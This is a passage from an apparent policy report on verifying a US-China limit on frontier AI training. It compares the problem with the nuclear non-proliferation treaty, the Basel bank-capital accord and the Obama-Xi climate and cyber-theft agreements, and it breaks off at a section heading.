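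The third task is to find out what a data center is running. Pretraining requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while a chatbot can serve each customer from a small group of chips. Inspectors could therefore monitor the traffic between groups of chips, or limit the capacity of the cables that connect them. But much of today's training consists of models generating answers and learning from the results, which looks a lot like serving customers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND, identifies six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices and programs for whistleblowers. Baker and his colleagues think these could eventually work together, but many of the technologies still need to be built or stress-tested.

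Inspectors would also need to examine training records. A developer can save copies of a model throughout training, along with the data used between each copy and the next. Inspectors then rerun randomly chosen segments of the training and check whether they get the same model. If a developer had falsified 5% of the segments, 60 random checks would find at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95^60). Researchers have tried this on small models, but rounding differences between chips complicate the comparison. Inspectors also can't use this method to detect undeclared training runs.

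The records contain trade secrets, so inspectors would need to check them without taking them away. A company could hand over a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A sealed computer would later confirm that the files match their fingerprints, rerun the chosen stretches, and report only whether they passed. Digital fingerprints are an ordinary technology, but there isn't yet a computer that both American and Chinese intelligence agencies would trust.

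Counting chips could not verify compliance with Amodei's waiting period, because it cannot show which model a researcher used on a particular day. Checking this would require someone inside the company. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but Beijing is unlikely to admit American evaluators to DeepSeek, or Washington to admit Chinese ones to Anthropic.

### How much computing power could stay hidden

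A rough calculation shows how much an imperfect count would matter. Suppose China has AI chips equivalent to 2 million of Nvidia's H100s (a round number for illustration) and inspectors miss 5% of them, or 100,000. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. The hidden chips would perform 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second if they could all work on one model.

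| Cap on a single training run | Time for 100,000 hidden chips to reach it | Hidden chips needed to reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| **10^24 operations** | 7 hours | About 80 |
| **10^26 operations** | 29 days | About 7,900 |
| **10^27 operations** | 9.5 months | About 79,000 |

The 5% assumption is a guess, but hiding 100,000 chips is plausible. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Inspectors with access to Chinese records should do better than American customs officials. If they missed only 1%, the hidden chips would still reach the lowest cap in about a day and a half, but the highest in almost four years.

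The hidden chips would also need about 140 megawatts of power, including cooling. A single site drawing that much power would be hard to hide. Twenty sites of 7 megawatts each could pass for ordinary data centers, although training one model across them would be slower.

A very low cap on training operations is extremely difficult to verify by counting chips, because a cheater needs so few. Scher and colleagues would therefore require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100 chips, which would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. That would mean inspecting a very large number of small computer rooms. A high cap is much easier to check but allows much more development. It would also protect less over time, because better training methods let developers build stronger models with the same number of operations.

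### Would either side cheat?

Bessent's objection rests on his prediction that China would not pause. Anthropic's condition in June was that laboratories have a way to see whether their rivals have slowed. Better inspection technology would help meet that condition but do little about Bessent's objection, because a government that doesn't want a limit won't sign one.

Whether China would want a limit depends heavily on how the limit is designed. The United States has far more computing capacity than China, so a cap on new data centers would lock in the American advantage. A cap on capability would erode that advantage, since Chinese developers could keep working until they caught up. Beijing would therefore have good reason to reject a cap on data centers, and Washington a cap on capability, even if neither intended to cheat. Amodei's proposal to combine coordinated pacing with continued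 export controls has the same weakness, because China would have to slow down while it is behind and accept measures meant to keep it there.

The Center for American Progress thinks self-interest could be enough without trust. It argues that the Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and that a rogue AI could threaten its rule. In its view, the party probably fears a model rushed out by an American company more than one from a Chinese laboratory, which it believes it can control. But that fear gives Beijing a reason to want the United States to hold back, just as each side wants the other to in a prisoner's dilemma. China would have a strong reason to limit its own developers only if its leaders came to fear Chinese models as well.

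Washington has a similar problem. American companies compete with one another as well as with China, and Lawfare notes that each may decide to keep going because it believes it is more careful than its rivals. Some American officials surely think the same about their country. Chinese inspectors would therefore need access to American data centers too, which Bessent did not mention in his reply.

The United States might be able to slow down a little without an agreement. In *America First*, mtslive points out that the case for coordination assumes China might otherwise overtake the United States. With a lead of seven to nine months, American developers could probably delay by two months and still be ahead. But they couldn't do this many times, and giving up part of the lead becomes riskier if AI is speeding up its own development.

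A limited agreement could extend that room without requiring much trust. Suppose both countries adopted Amodei's longer waiting period of 90 days. A company that secretly ignored it would gain at most three months' use of each new model for research. This advantage could add up over several models, but it would be much smaller than what a government could gain by secretly training models during a multiyear freeze. Inspections could therefore be less intrusive, and whistleblowers might be enough to deter most cheating. The agreement would also provide less safety, as Häggström would surely object. Its main value might be practical, because the two countries would have to develop and test the inspection methods that a stricter limit would need.

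Either kind of agreement would leave developers in other countries free to continue. About 18% of the world's AI computing capacity is outside the United States and China. That is more than China has, although American companies run some of it. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the employees' letter, thinks an agreement between the two countries would be enough to begin with and that others would follow. He is probably right for the next few years, because almost every developer elsewhere depends on American chip designs and the US government could cut off supplies. A longer cap would also need the cooperation of Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which make most of the advanced chips, memory and chipmaking machines that any new competitor would have to buy.

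## Two precedents from other fields: nuclear non-proliferation and bank capital

Twice in the twentieth century, two governments drafted a rule for a dangerous activity and most of the world later adopted it. The United States and the Soviet Union presented a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in August 1967, and American and British regulators proposed a common rule for bank capital in January 1987. This history gives some support to Dean Ball's expectation that other countries would follow an American-Chinese agreement. But in both cases, other countries needed more than a shared draft. Countries without nuclear weapons demanded changes to the treaty before signing, and Japan accepted the banking rule partly because its banks wanted to do business in New York and London.

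### Identical drafts with a blank article

Washington and Moscow controlled the forum that negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). According to a State Department history, they set up the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee by bilateral agreement in 1961. They chaired it together in Geneva. Its members included allies of each superpower and eight countries from neither alliance, including India, Brazil, Mexico and Sweden. France refused to take its seat, and China was not a member.

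The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. *The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* quotes President John F. Kennedy's fear of a world in the 1970s where "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had it. The Soviet Union worried most about West Germany, and would not accept a treaty while the United States was planning a NATO fleet whose nuclear missiles member countries would control together. The United States had given up that plan by the end of 1966 to get a joint draft.

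On August 24, 1967, the two delegations submitted separate but identical texts. Johnson (1967), in *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty*, argued that the issue was "not whether some have nuclear weapons while others do not" but whether nations would prevent a bad situation from becoming worse. Still, the draft made that division permanent by letting the five countries that had already tested a weapon keep theirs while everyone else promised never to get one. The National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversations* (1967) records that two weeks earlier, Moscow's terms for joint submission had also included a veto over amendments for the nuclear powers.

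The negotiators left Article III, on inspections, blank. Time's *Disarmament* called it a "vital article" and noted that inspections had been one of the main obstacles to a treaty all along. The Soviet Union wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to inspect the countries without nuclear weapons. But West Germany, Italy and their neighbors already had inspectors from Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency, and did not want a second set. Soviet officials thought relying on Euratom amounted to West Germany and its friends inspecting themselves. The State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* shows the two chairmen also arguing over whether the article's first sentence should mention nuclear energy or particular materials.

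The Soviet delegation then proposed a compromise, and the chief American negotiator, William Foster, recommended trying it out on the allies, according to a document at the National Security Archive. By January 18, 1968, the chairmen had a full text. It let countries sign inspection agreements with the IAEA individually or as a group, so Euratom could keep its inspectors while the IAEA checked their findings.

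Leaving the article blank was risky, but it let other governments start bargaining over the rest of the treaty five months earlier and publicly committed the two superpowers to finishing it. Washington and Beijing could similarly publish a testing protocol with the capability threshold left open.

### What the other countries won

The superpowers' draft offered other countries little in return for giving up nuclear weapons. Mexico suggested moving several promises from the nonbinding preamble into the articles. The American delegation got permission to negotiate these changes with the Soviets, according to another document at the National Security Archive. Italy objected to an unlimited commitment, and Sweden wanted regular reviews. The treaty had changed considerably by the time it opened for signature on July 1, 1968.

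| | Draft of August 1967 | Treaty of July 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspections (Article III)** | Blank | IAEA inspections for countries without nuclear weapons |
| **Peaceful use (Article IV)** | A right to nuclear energy and to exchange information | Also exchange of equipment and materials, with attention to developing countries |
| **Disarmament (Article VI)** | Preamble only | A duty to negotiate "in good faith" |
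| **Duration** | Unlimited | 25 years, then a decision on extension |
| **Reviews** | One conference after five years | Further conferences every five years if a majority asks |

Some of these gains came very late. On May 31, while the General Assembly's First Committee was debating the treaty, the two superpowers accepted more changes, including the stronger promise on equipment and materials (United Nations, 1968). The Assembly endorsed the text twelve days later by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions.

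Article IV was the most valuable at the time, because many governments expected nuclear power to become a major source of energy. Article VI was much weaker. It set no deadline for disarmament, and the world's stockpile kept growing until 1986, when it reached about 70,000 warheads. The treaty's 25-year term gave the other members leverage. When it ended in 1995, the nuclear powers wanted a permanent treaty, and they had to promise a nuclear test ban and stronger reviews to get one. They completed the test ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force.

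About 190 countries eventually joined the NPT, but some important ones took decades. China, which denounced it as a fraud by the two superpowers, stayed out until 1992, as did France. South Africa joined in 1991 after dismantling six weapons it had built in secret. Argentina waited until 1995 and Brazil until 1998. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later.

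Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared. It is hard to say how much the Non-Proliferation Treaty contributed to this. Most of its members never had a serious weapons program, and American security guarantees gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to want one. The treaty probably mattered most for undecided governments, because each could give up the option knowing that its neighbors were doing the same.

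### How the IAEA made cheating visible

That reassurance required inspections. Under the treaty, a country without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors then check its records, take samples and measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone moved material between visits. They look especially for missing amounts large enough for a bomb, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms for plutonium.

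Inspections did not stop North Korea from building a bomb, but they revealed its cheating to other governments 13 years before its first nuclear test. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, on a single occasion. Inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. The agency asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in 1993 the agency's board reported it to the UN Security Council.

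Iraq shows the weakness of relying on declarations. It belonged to the treaty and regularly passed inspections of its declared material while running a large secret program elsewhere. Inspectors discovered the program's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. In response, the IAEA drew up an additional agreement in 1997 that gives inspectors more information and wider access, but countries can choose whether to sign it.

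Suppliers strengthened the inspection system by restricting exports. The treaty forbids members to export nuclear material and specialized equipment to countries without nuclear weapons unless the IAEA inspects the material. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their controls, and in 1992 they began requiring buyers to accept inspection of all their nuclear material as a condition of major new sales.

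The NPT is less helpful on how the United States and China could check on each other. It never required inspections of the five recognized nuclear powers. The United States offered to allow some inspections at its civilian plants, mainly to persuade West Germany and Japan that their industries would not be at a disadvantage. The United States and the Soviet Union were able to agree on a draft partly because the treaty's burdens fell mostly on other countries.

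### From a complaint by American banks to a common rule

A bank's capital is roughly the money its shareholders have put in plus the profits it has kept. It absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. But capital is expensive, so a bank with less of it can undercut its competitors. Kapstein (1989), in *Resolving the regulator's dilemma*, gives the example of two banks that each have $100 in assets, one with $5 in capital and the other with $2.50. If both banks' shareholders expect a 50% return on their capital, the safer bank must earn $2.50 on its assets and the riskier one only $1.25.

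American regulators faced this problem after 1982, when Mexico, Argentina and Brazil announced that they could not service their debts. The nine largest American banks had made loans to those countries worth 140% of the banks' capital, according to Oatley's *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*. Congress agreed to put more money into the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which was helping the debtors, but wanted the banks to hold more capital. The banks replied that higher capital requirements would help their foreign rivals, particularly the Japanese.

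Oatley writes that Congress therefore made higher requirements at home depend on an international agreement. The history in *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation* suggests that they depended less on an agreement than this implies. A 1983 law gave American regulators the power to set capital requirements and told the Federal Reserve to encourage other countries to strengthen theirs. The regulators agreed on higher requirements in 1984 and 1985, well before any foreign government had agreed to a common rule.

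Those requirements treated a safe government bond and a risky business loan alike. In January 1986, American regulators proposed adjusting them for risk, and the banks again complained about foreign competition. Britain already had a similar system, so the Americans put their proposal on hold that autumn and worked with the Bank of England (Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 1987). The two countries published a joint plan on January 8, 1987, after about three months of talks.

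The Bank of England's *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987) defined capital and sorted assets into five classes of risk. It did not yet set a minimum capital ratio, and it let each country treat some assets differently. The regulators hoped other countries would use the approach as a basis. Time reported that Paul Volcker, who chaired the Federal Reserve, called the plan a "breakthrough".

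Japan was the most important country to win over. American and British regulators had started talking to Japanese officials in late 1986, before publishing their plan. Japanese banks owned many shares worth far more than they had paid for them, and Japan's regulators let them count 70% of these unrealized gains, known as hidden reserves, as capital. American and British rules did not count these gains at all. According to an August 1987 Wall Street Journal headline cited by Kapstein, Japanese banks were strengthening their capital in response to American and European pressure.

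In April 1987, the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and regulators from twelve countries, took up the American-British plan, and it published a draft agreement on December 10. The final version let banks count 45% of hidden reserves, but only as supplementary capital, which could not exceed the core capital from shareholders and published profits. Japan thus kept only part of its existing rule.

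### Eight percent of what?

The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (July 1988), usually called the Basel Accord, required international banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. At least half of this minimum had to be core capital. The capital required for each asset was its value times its risk weight times 8%.

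| $100 million of | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| **Loans to companies** | 100% | $8 million |
| **Home mortgages** | 50% | $4 million |
| **Loans to banks in rich countries** | 20% | $1.6 million |
| **Most rich-country government debt** | 0% | Nothing |

"Rich countries" here mostly means members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). National regulators could be stricter, and some used a small weight for government bonds. They examined their own countries' banks, so compliance did not require international inspectors. Investors could see a bank's core capital in its published accounts, but only the bank and its home regulator knew the size of its hidden reserves.

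The compromise over hidden reserves unintentionally left Japanese banks vulnerable to a fall in share prices. Suppose a bank had $100 million in weighted assets, $4 million in core capital and $9 million in unrealized gains on shares. It could count about $4 million of those gains and just meet the 8% requirement. If the gains fell by half, it could count only about $2 million and would have to raise new capital or cut its weighted assets by a quarter. Japanese share prices fell by more than 60% between the end of 1989 and August 1992, so many Japanese banks faced this choice just before the deadline.

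The rule was also easy to game. A loan to a very safe company required as much capital as a loan to a heavily indebted start-up, which paid more interest. Banks therefore had a reason to choose the riskier borrower. Oatley adds that banks packaged and sold their safest loans, which left the weaker ones on their books. A capability threshold for AI could have the same problem if developers learned to keep their models just below it without making them safer.

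### Why over 100 countries adopted it

The Basel Committee had no power to make even its own members follow the rule. Yet more than 100 countries had adopted it by the late 1990s, according to Quillin, who stresses that there was no systematic political campaign for it either. The committee did send the text to regulators worldwide and encourage them to apply it to international banks.

Market access was probably one reason. A foreign bank needs permission to open a branch in New York or London, and regulators there could ask whether it met the standard. Even a bank without foreign branches borrows from other banks, which may charge more if its capital looks low. Quillin writes that regulators wanted others to see them enforcing the rule. The IMF and the World Bank also promoted it in the countries they advised. It helped that the formula was simple and a regulator could copy it without joining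 anything.

Adopting the rule did not always make banks safer. The ratio depends on how honestly a bank values its loans. If a regulator lets a bank pretend that a bankrupt customer will repay, the bank can report a ratio of 8% when it has almost no capital left. Japanese regulators often allowed this in the 1990s, even though Japan had helped negotiate the accord. The rule's wide adoption is therefore better evidence that a standard can spread than that it works.

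### A shared problem or a way to shift costs?

Kapstein thinks the agreement solved a problem that all the main banking countries shared. Each wanted safe banks, but none wanted to drive business abroad, so they competed by loosening their rules. In his account, market changes and a common understanding of the risks made an agreement possible, and American and British leadership brought about one that was better for all these countries.

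*Redistributive Cooperation* (Oatley and Nabors, 1998) argues that the 1988 Basel Accord on bank capital did not benefit every country that signed it. In its account, American politicians wanted stricter banking rules without angering American banks, so they sought an international rule that would shift income from Japanese banks to American ones. The paper argues that Japan agreed only because the United States used its power in financial markets to make the status quo impossible to maintain.

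Their argument explains how a government can freely sign an agreement that makes it worse off. Suppose, for illustration, that Japan valued the old rules at 0, the new ones at −1 and the loss of American and British business at −3. Japan would reject the new rules if it could keep the old ones. But if regulators in New York and London threatened to restrict banks that didn't comply, Japan would have to choose between −1 and −3, and it would sign.

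The sequence of events supports Oatley and Nabors on American motives. American regulators turned to Britain after their own banks complained about foreign competition, as the New York Fed's article openly states. *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation* also concludes that fair competition seems to have outweighed stability as a goal. British banks already met the 8% requirement, so Britain gave up little.

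Their claim that the agreement offered no joint gains is less convincing. Banks lend to one another across borders, so an American bank is safer if the Japanese banks it lends to have more capital, and vice versa. Japan had recently introduced its own capital guidelines, which suggests that its regulators saw a problem too. And if the American negotiators had simply wanted to hurt Japanese banks, they would hardly have let those banks count 45% of their hidden reserves as capital. The agreement probably made banking somewhat safer while putting most of the cost on Japan.

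Beijing is likely to suspect the same of any American testing standard. American AI companies have much the same reason as the banks did to want foreign rivals to follow the rules they face at home. But the United States has less leverage over China than it had over Japan, a military ally whose banks were expanding in America. Chinese developers earn little from American customers and give many of their models away. A threat to close the American market would therefore not be enough, and Washington would have to offer Beijing a real benefit.

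### What frontier AI has in common with each

Four features helped these agreements spread, and frontier AI has some of them.

| | Nuclear weapons | Bank capital | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Few producers** | A handful of countries supplied the key equipment | Many banks, but a few countries dominated | A few American companies, dozens of Chinese ones and very few makers of advanced chips |
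| **Something to measure** | Kilograms of plutonium or uranium | Capital as a share of weighted assets | Chips and test scores |
| **Control over market access** | Exporters could refuse fuel and equipment | Regulators could refuse a license | Strong for chips and hosted models, weak for open-weight models |
| **Inspecting body** | The IAEA | National regulators | National testing bodies, with little power to stop a release |

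Chips are the part of AI that most closely resembles nuclear material. They are physical objects made in a few factories, and suppliers can refuse to sell them. But a bomb needs about as much plutonium today as it did in 1968, whereas better training methods keep reducing the number of chips needed to train a model of a given capability.

A shared test for models has more in common with bank capital rules than with nuclear non-proliferation. It needs a common method and a minimum score, which national bodies could apply without a treaty or foreign inspectors. Regulators could keep their own stricter rules. The main weakness is that a test score is less reliable than a capital ratio, since it depends on how hard the tester tries. AI developers also don't usually need a license to operate, so a regulator that finds a problem may have no license to revoke.

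A skeptic could object that AI resembles neither case. A model's parameters are easy to copy and send, unlike plutonium. Bank regulators had decades of failures to learn from, while no AI model has yet caused the kind of catastrophe that governments most want to prevent. AI is also useful in almost every industry, so a country that gives up a powerful model loses far more than one that gives up nuclear weapons.

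These differences are real, and the one about copying is the most serious. Neither the IAEA nor the Basel Committee had to deal with a product that its maker could give to the whole world in an afternoon. But the precedents can still apply without AI resembling them in every respect. An American cloud company can refuse to host an untested model, just as a London regulator can refuse to license a weak bank.

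The precedents are less encouraging about whether the two powers can agree in the first place. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, but the non-proliferation treaty they negotiated mainly restricted other countries. The United States and Britain accepted capital requirements for their own banks, but they were allies with similar systems. The United States and China would have a harder task, because they are rivals and would have to accept limits on their own companies.

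The two governments would also have to update their rules much faster than the Basel Committee did. In 1999 the committee proposed replacing its crude risk weights, but it didn't finish the new version until 2004, partly because each country defended the rules that suited its own banks. By then the original weights were 16 years old. An AI test can become outdated in a few months, so the two governments would do better to agree on how to choose and replace tests, and let technical staff set the tests without a new agreement each time.

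## Earlier US-China agreements on climate and on commercial hacking

Barack Obama and Xi Jinping twice agreed on limits for their own countries. In Beijing in November 2014 they announced targets for greenhouse gas emissions, and in Washington in September 2015 they promised that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking. Both agreements resemble the AI dialogue more than the nuclear treaty or the Basel Accord do, because the same two rivals made them. Other countries quickly copied wording from both, but Washington and Beijing were less reliable about keeping their promises.

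### The pledges of November 2014

In the *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014), each president stated what his country intended to do after 2020. At the time, the two countries produced over a third of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, according to the White House.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Main target** | Emissions 26–28% below the 2005 level in 2025 | Carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030 |
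| **Further aim** | "Best efforts" to reach 28% | "Best efforts" to peak early |
| **Energy** | No target | About 20% from non-fossil sources by 2030 |

Anyone can check the American target against published emissions data. China's target is looser because it sets no limit on how high emissions may peak, and nobody can be sure that they have peaked until they have fallen for several years. The energy target also allows fossil fuel use to grow. Suppose a country uses 100 units of energy, 90 of them from fossil fuels. If its total use grows to 150 units while the non-fossil share doubles to 20%, it burns 120 units of fossil fuel, a third more than before.

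China had long argued that rich countries caused most of the warming so far and should cut first, so it was unlikely to accept equal targets. Neither pledge depended on the other, and the announcement included no inspections or penalties. The presidents said they hoped to inspire other countries to make their own pledges, preferably by the first quarter of 2015.

### Six words in Lima

By 2014, UN climate negotiators had argued for two decades about which countries had to act. The 1992 climate convention gave all countries "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities" and listed the developed ones in an annex. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, only developed countries had to limit their emissions. China still counted as developing in 2014, although it emitted more than any other country. The United States wanted to end this division, while many developing countries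 wanted to keep it as a matter of basic fairness.

The Center for Climate and Energy Solutions' *Differentiation in a 2015 Climate Agreement* (2015) notes that the 2011 Durban decision, which launched the talks on a new agreement, left the principle out, largely because governments disagreed about its meaning. Obama and Xi restored it and added a phrase, calling for an agreement that reflected the principle "in light of different national circumstances".

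A month later, the same dispute nearly caused the annual UN conference in Lima to fail. King's *Warming relationship between superpowers key as countries work towards global emissions deal* describes how the American envoy, Todd Stern, met his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, when the talks had run a day over. They proposed the wording from their own announcement, and the conference adopted it. China's support mattered because it belonged to a group of developing countries that had made the principle its top priority, as Third World Network's *TWN Lima Update No. 26* (2014) points out.

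Each camp could present the result as a success. According to Beijing Review (2014), an early draft had omitted the principle, so by this account the phrase restored something that many developing countries considered a red line. Jacobs (2014) wrote that the phrase had breached the "firewall" between rich and poor countries. India's environment minister told reporters he "had what he wanted". Alden Meyer of the Union of Concerned Scientists said in Daily Herald's *At U.N. climate talks, a crack in rich-poor barrier* that both sides might be able to interpret the compromise as they chose. This vagueness helped in Lima, where governments only had to agree on a principle, but it would be a serious flaw in a protocol for testing AI models.

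Negotiators used the phrase again in the Paris Agreement of December 2015, changing only "in light of" to "in the light of". It appears in the preamble (Centre for International Law, *2015 Paris Agreement*, 2015) and in Article 2, which sets the temperature goal and says how countries should implement the agreement. The 1992 list did not adjust for changes in a country's circumstances, but the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions thought the addition could let responsibilities under the principle change with them.

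### How much of Paris came from the announcement

Under the Paris Agreement, every country sets its own target, as the United States and China had done, but this idea was older than their announcement. Governments had made national pledges under the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, and in Warsaw in 2013 they invited every country to submit an "intended nationally determined contribution" before Paris. According to the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions' *Outcomes of the U.N. Climate Change Conference in Lima* (2014), the Warsaw decision already appeared to suggest the broad shape of the new agreement, a combination of national targets and common rules. The European Union had also adopted its 2030 target about three weeks before Obama and Xi announced their targets.

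The announcement showed how the system could work for countries that would never accept the same target. Under the Lima decision, a country could choose its own baseline and offer a numerical target, an aspirational goal or a set of policies, according to the World Economic Forum's *What should we watch for at the Paris climate talks?* (2015). India, for example, promised to cut its emissions per unit of economic output by 33–35%, which let its total emissions keep rising. More than 180 countries had submitted a contribution by the end of the Paris conference.

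Critics thought the two countries had set a bad example. ZNetwork's *How the US-China deal subverted the Lima climate talks* argues that their voluntary pledges ended hopes for mandatory cuts. Common Dreams' *Why the U.S.-China Climate Deal Is Bad News for Climate Activists* (2015) says many developing countries felt they had to sign once China had joined the rich countries in promoting the new phrase. The second complaint is more convincing. Mandatory cuts were already very unlikely, because the US Senate would not have approved them and China had refused them for years. But smaller countries did have little chance of changing a phrase the two largest emitters had agreed on.

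The two governments made less progress on how to check the pledges. A second joint statement, in September 2015, endorsed an "enhanced transparency system", but China did not promise to report in detail every two years. The next month, the Congressional Research Service (2015), which advises the US Congress, noted that China had so far resisted reporting rules comparable to those for rich countries. In Paris, the United States, the European Union and other developed countries secured a common system of regular reports and expert review, with flexibility for developing countries. The wider talks therefore did more than the bilateral ones to make the pledges easier to check.

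The White House's *U.S.-China Climate Change Cooperation Outcomes* (2016) calls American and Chinese leadership "a major contributor" to the Paris Agreement. That is fair, although the agreement would probably have been based on national pledges anyway. The two countries' 2014 joint announcement supplied the phrase that broke the deadlock in Lima and removed most of the doubt about whether the two largest emitters would take part. It also led to cooperation that helped the agreement take effect early. The agreement needed at least 55 countries with at least 55% of the world's emissions to join before it could take effect. The United States and China, which together accounted for about 38% of emissions, joined at the same time in September 2016, and the agreement took effect two months later.

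### Two American withdrawals

Obama joined the Paris Agreement without asking the Senate, which would almost certainly have rejected it. On the last day of the Paris talks, American negotiators had insisted on changing "shall" to "should" in the article on developed countries' emissions cuts (Article 4.4; Bodansky 2017, *The Paris Climate Change Agreement*), because a legally binding target might have required the Senate's consent. The change made it easier for Obama to join, but a later president could also leave without the Senate's consent.

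Trump announced the first US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in June 2017. It took effect in November 2020, and the United States rejoined under Joe Biden three months later. Trump's second withdrawal took effect on January 27, 2026, and the United States is also due to leave the 1992 climate convention in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026).

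The United States missed the target Obama announced in Beijing. Its emissions in 2025 were roughly a fifth below the 2005 level and rising. KSL's *US is a big reason for the world losing ground*, an Associated Press report on UN findings, says US emissions grew by 133 million tons that year, about 70% of the total increase in countries whose emissions went up. The withdrawals don't explain the whole shortfall, because the Supreme Court had suspended Obama's main rule for power plants in February 2016, before Trump won the presidency. China did better on its energy target, where the non-fossil share reached almost 20% by 2024, according to official figures.

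No other country followed the United States out of the agreement after the first withdrawal. *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* (Gelles and Friedman, 2026) reported that 197 nations would be represented at this year's UN climate conference, which opened in Antalya, Turkey, on November 9. The United States stayed away for the second year in a row. It has also stopped helping vulnerable countries pay for the effects of climate change, and other members can't easily replace that money.

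The UN now projects slightly more warming than it did last year if countries keep their promises, partly because the United States withdrew its own. The UN's projection based on countries' current path did not change, which suggests that Washington had already stopped acting on its promise. The Antalya conference also ended without an overall deal, but the United States did not attend, so it did not block one. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, Britain and several climate-vulnerable nations rejected the proposed pact, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels. Governments still adopted many smaller decisions.

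### The promise not to steal trade secrets

Obama had threatened China before the hacking agreement. In May 2014 his Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and in April 2015 he authorized sanctions on foreign hackers. By that September, officials were reportedly preparing to sanction Chinese companies. Obama called the theft "an act of aggression that has to stop" nine days before he and Xi announced their agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*.

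Obama and Xi promised on September 25, 2015 that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a competitive advantage. Obama said the same day that the United States didn't spy for commercial gain (transcript at the American Presidency Project), so it gave up little. Both governments could still hack for national security, and either could deny knowing what a contractor was doing.

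The line between commercial and security spying is hard to draw. *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American security company FireEye, points out that stolen navigation technology could serve military and economic ends equally well, so an investigator would have to learn who used it afterwards. Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain* shows that the two governments also promised to help each other investigate hacking from their territory. They promised to review this cooperation twice a year, and they set up a hotline for disputes but no way to verify the main promise.

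China made a similar promise to Britain within a month. Fifty-two days after the announcement in Washington, on November 16, the G20 leaders affirmed that "no country should conduct or support ICT-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage, as quoted by Lawfare (ICT is information and communications technology). The G20 text was broader than the Washington one because it dropped "knowingly", but weaker because it changed "will" to "should". China made similar commitments to Australia and Canada in 2017.

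Obama said in Washington Examiner's *G20 leaders get tough on cyber espionage* that his government had drafted the G20 norms, and The White House's *G-20 Summit in Antalya, Turkey* (2015) says they built on his agreement with Xi. American officials had been trying for years to separate commercial spying from ordinary spying. Once China, the country they most often accused of commercial spying, had accepted the distinction, other G20 members had little reason to object.

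### Why the intrusions fell

FireEye's report gives some of the best public evidence on whether China kept its commitment. The company examined 72 groups it suspected of operating in China or supporting Chinese state interests, and identified 262 successful intrusions by them between early 2013 and mid-2016. Of these intrusions, 182 were in the United States and the rest were in 25 other countries and territories. The number of intrusions active in a month fell from more than 60 in February 2013 to a handful in April 2016, according to China Watch Canada's *Chinese hacking activity down sharply* (2016), a repost of a news story.

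Chinese commercial hacking in the US began to fall in mid-2014, over a year before Obama and Xi made their agreement. The agreement therefore can't have started the fall, though it may have helped keep hacking low afterwards. FireEye saw another drop before Xi's visit and suggested that Beijing might have arranged it to avoid bad publicity. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016) reported the fall as a sign that Beijing appeared to be keeping its pledge.

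American pressure fits the timing better. The United States charged the five officers in May 2014, just before the decline began. The threat of sanctions came later, so it could only have reinforced the trend. FireEye also cites public exposure as a factor, including its own 2013 report on a Chinese military hacking unit, though as a security company it has an interest in that explanation.

Xi was meanwhile reorganizing the armed forces and cracking down on officials who used state resources for personal gain. Some military hackers may have been stealing for private clients, and tighter control would have stopped them whatever Washington did. Xi took charge of a new central group on internet security in February 2014, early enough to have contributed to the decline in hacking. But he didn't move the military's hackers into a new force until the end of 2015, after most of the decline.

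FireEye concludes that all these pressures contributed and that the agreement was "one point amongst dramatic changes". The data can't show much more about how much each one mattered. They cover only what FireEye could see, mostly through its customers and investigations, so the numbers would also have fallen if hackers had become stealthier or chosen other victims. Some did choose other victims. *Chinese economic cyber espionage plummets in the US*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, describes new activity against Russia, India, Japan and South Korea. Thirteen groups also continued to break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement. Their targets included semiconductor firms, although FireEye did not see them take data in those cases.

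### The return of commercial hacking

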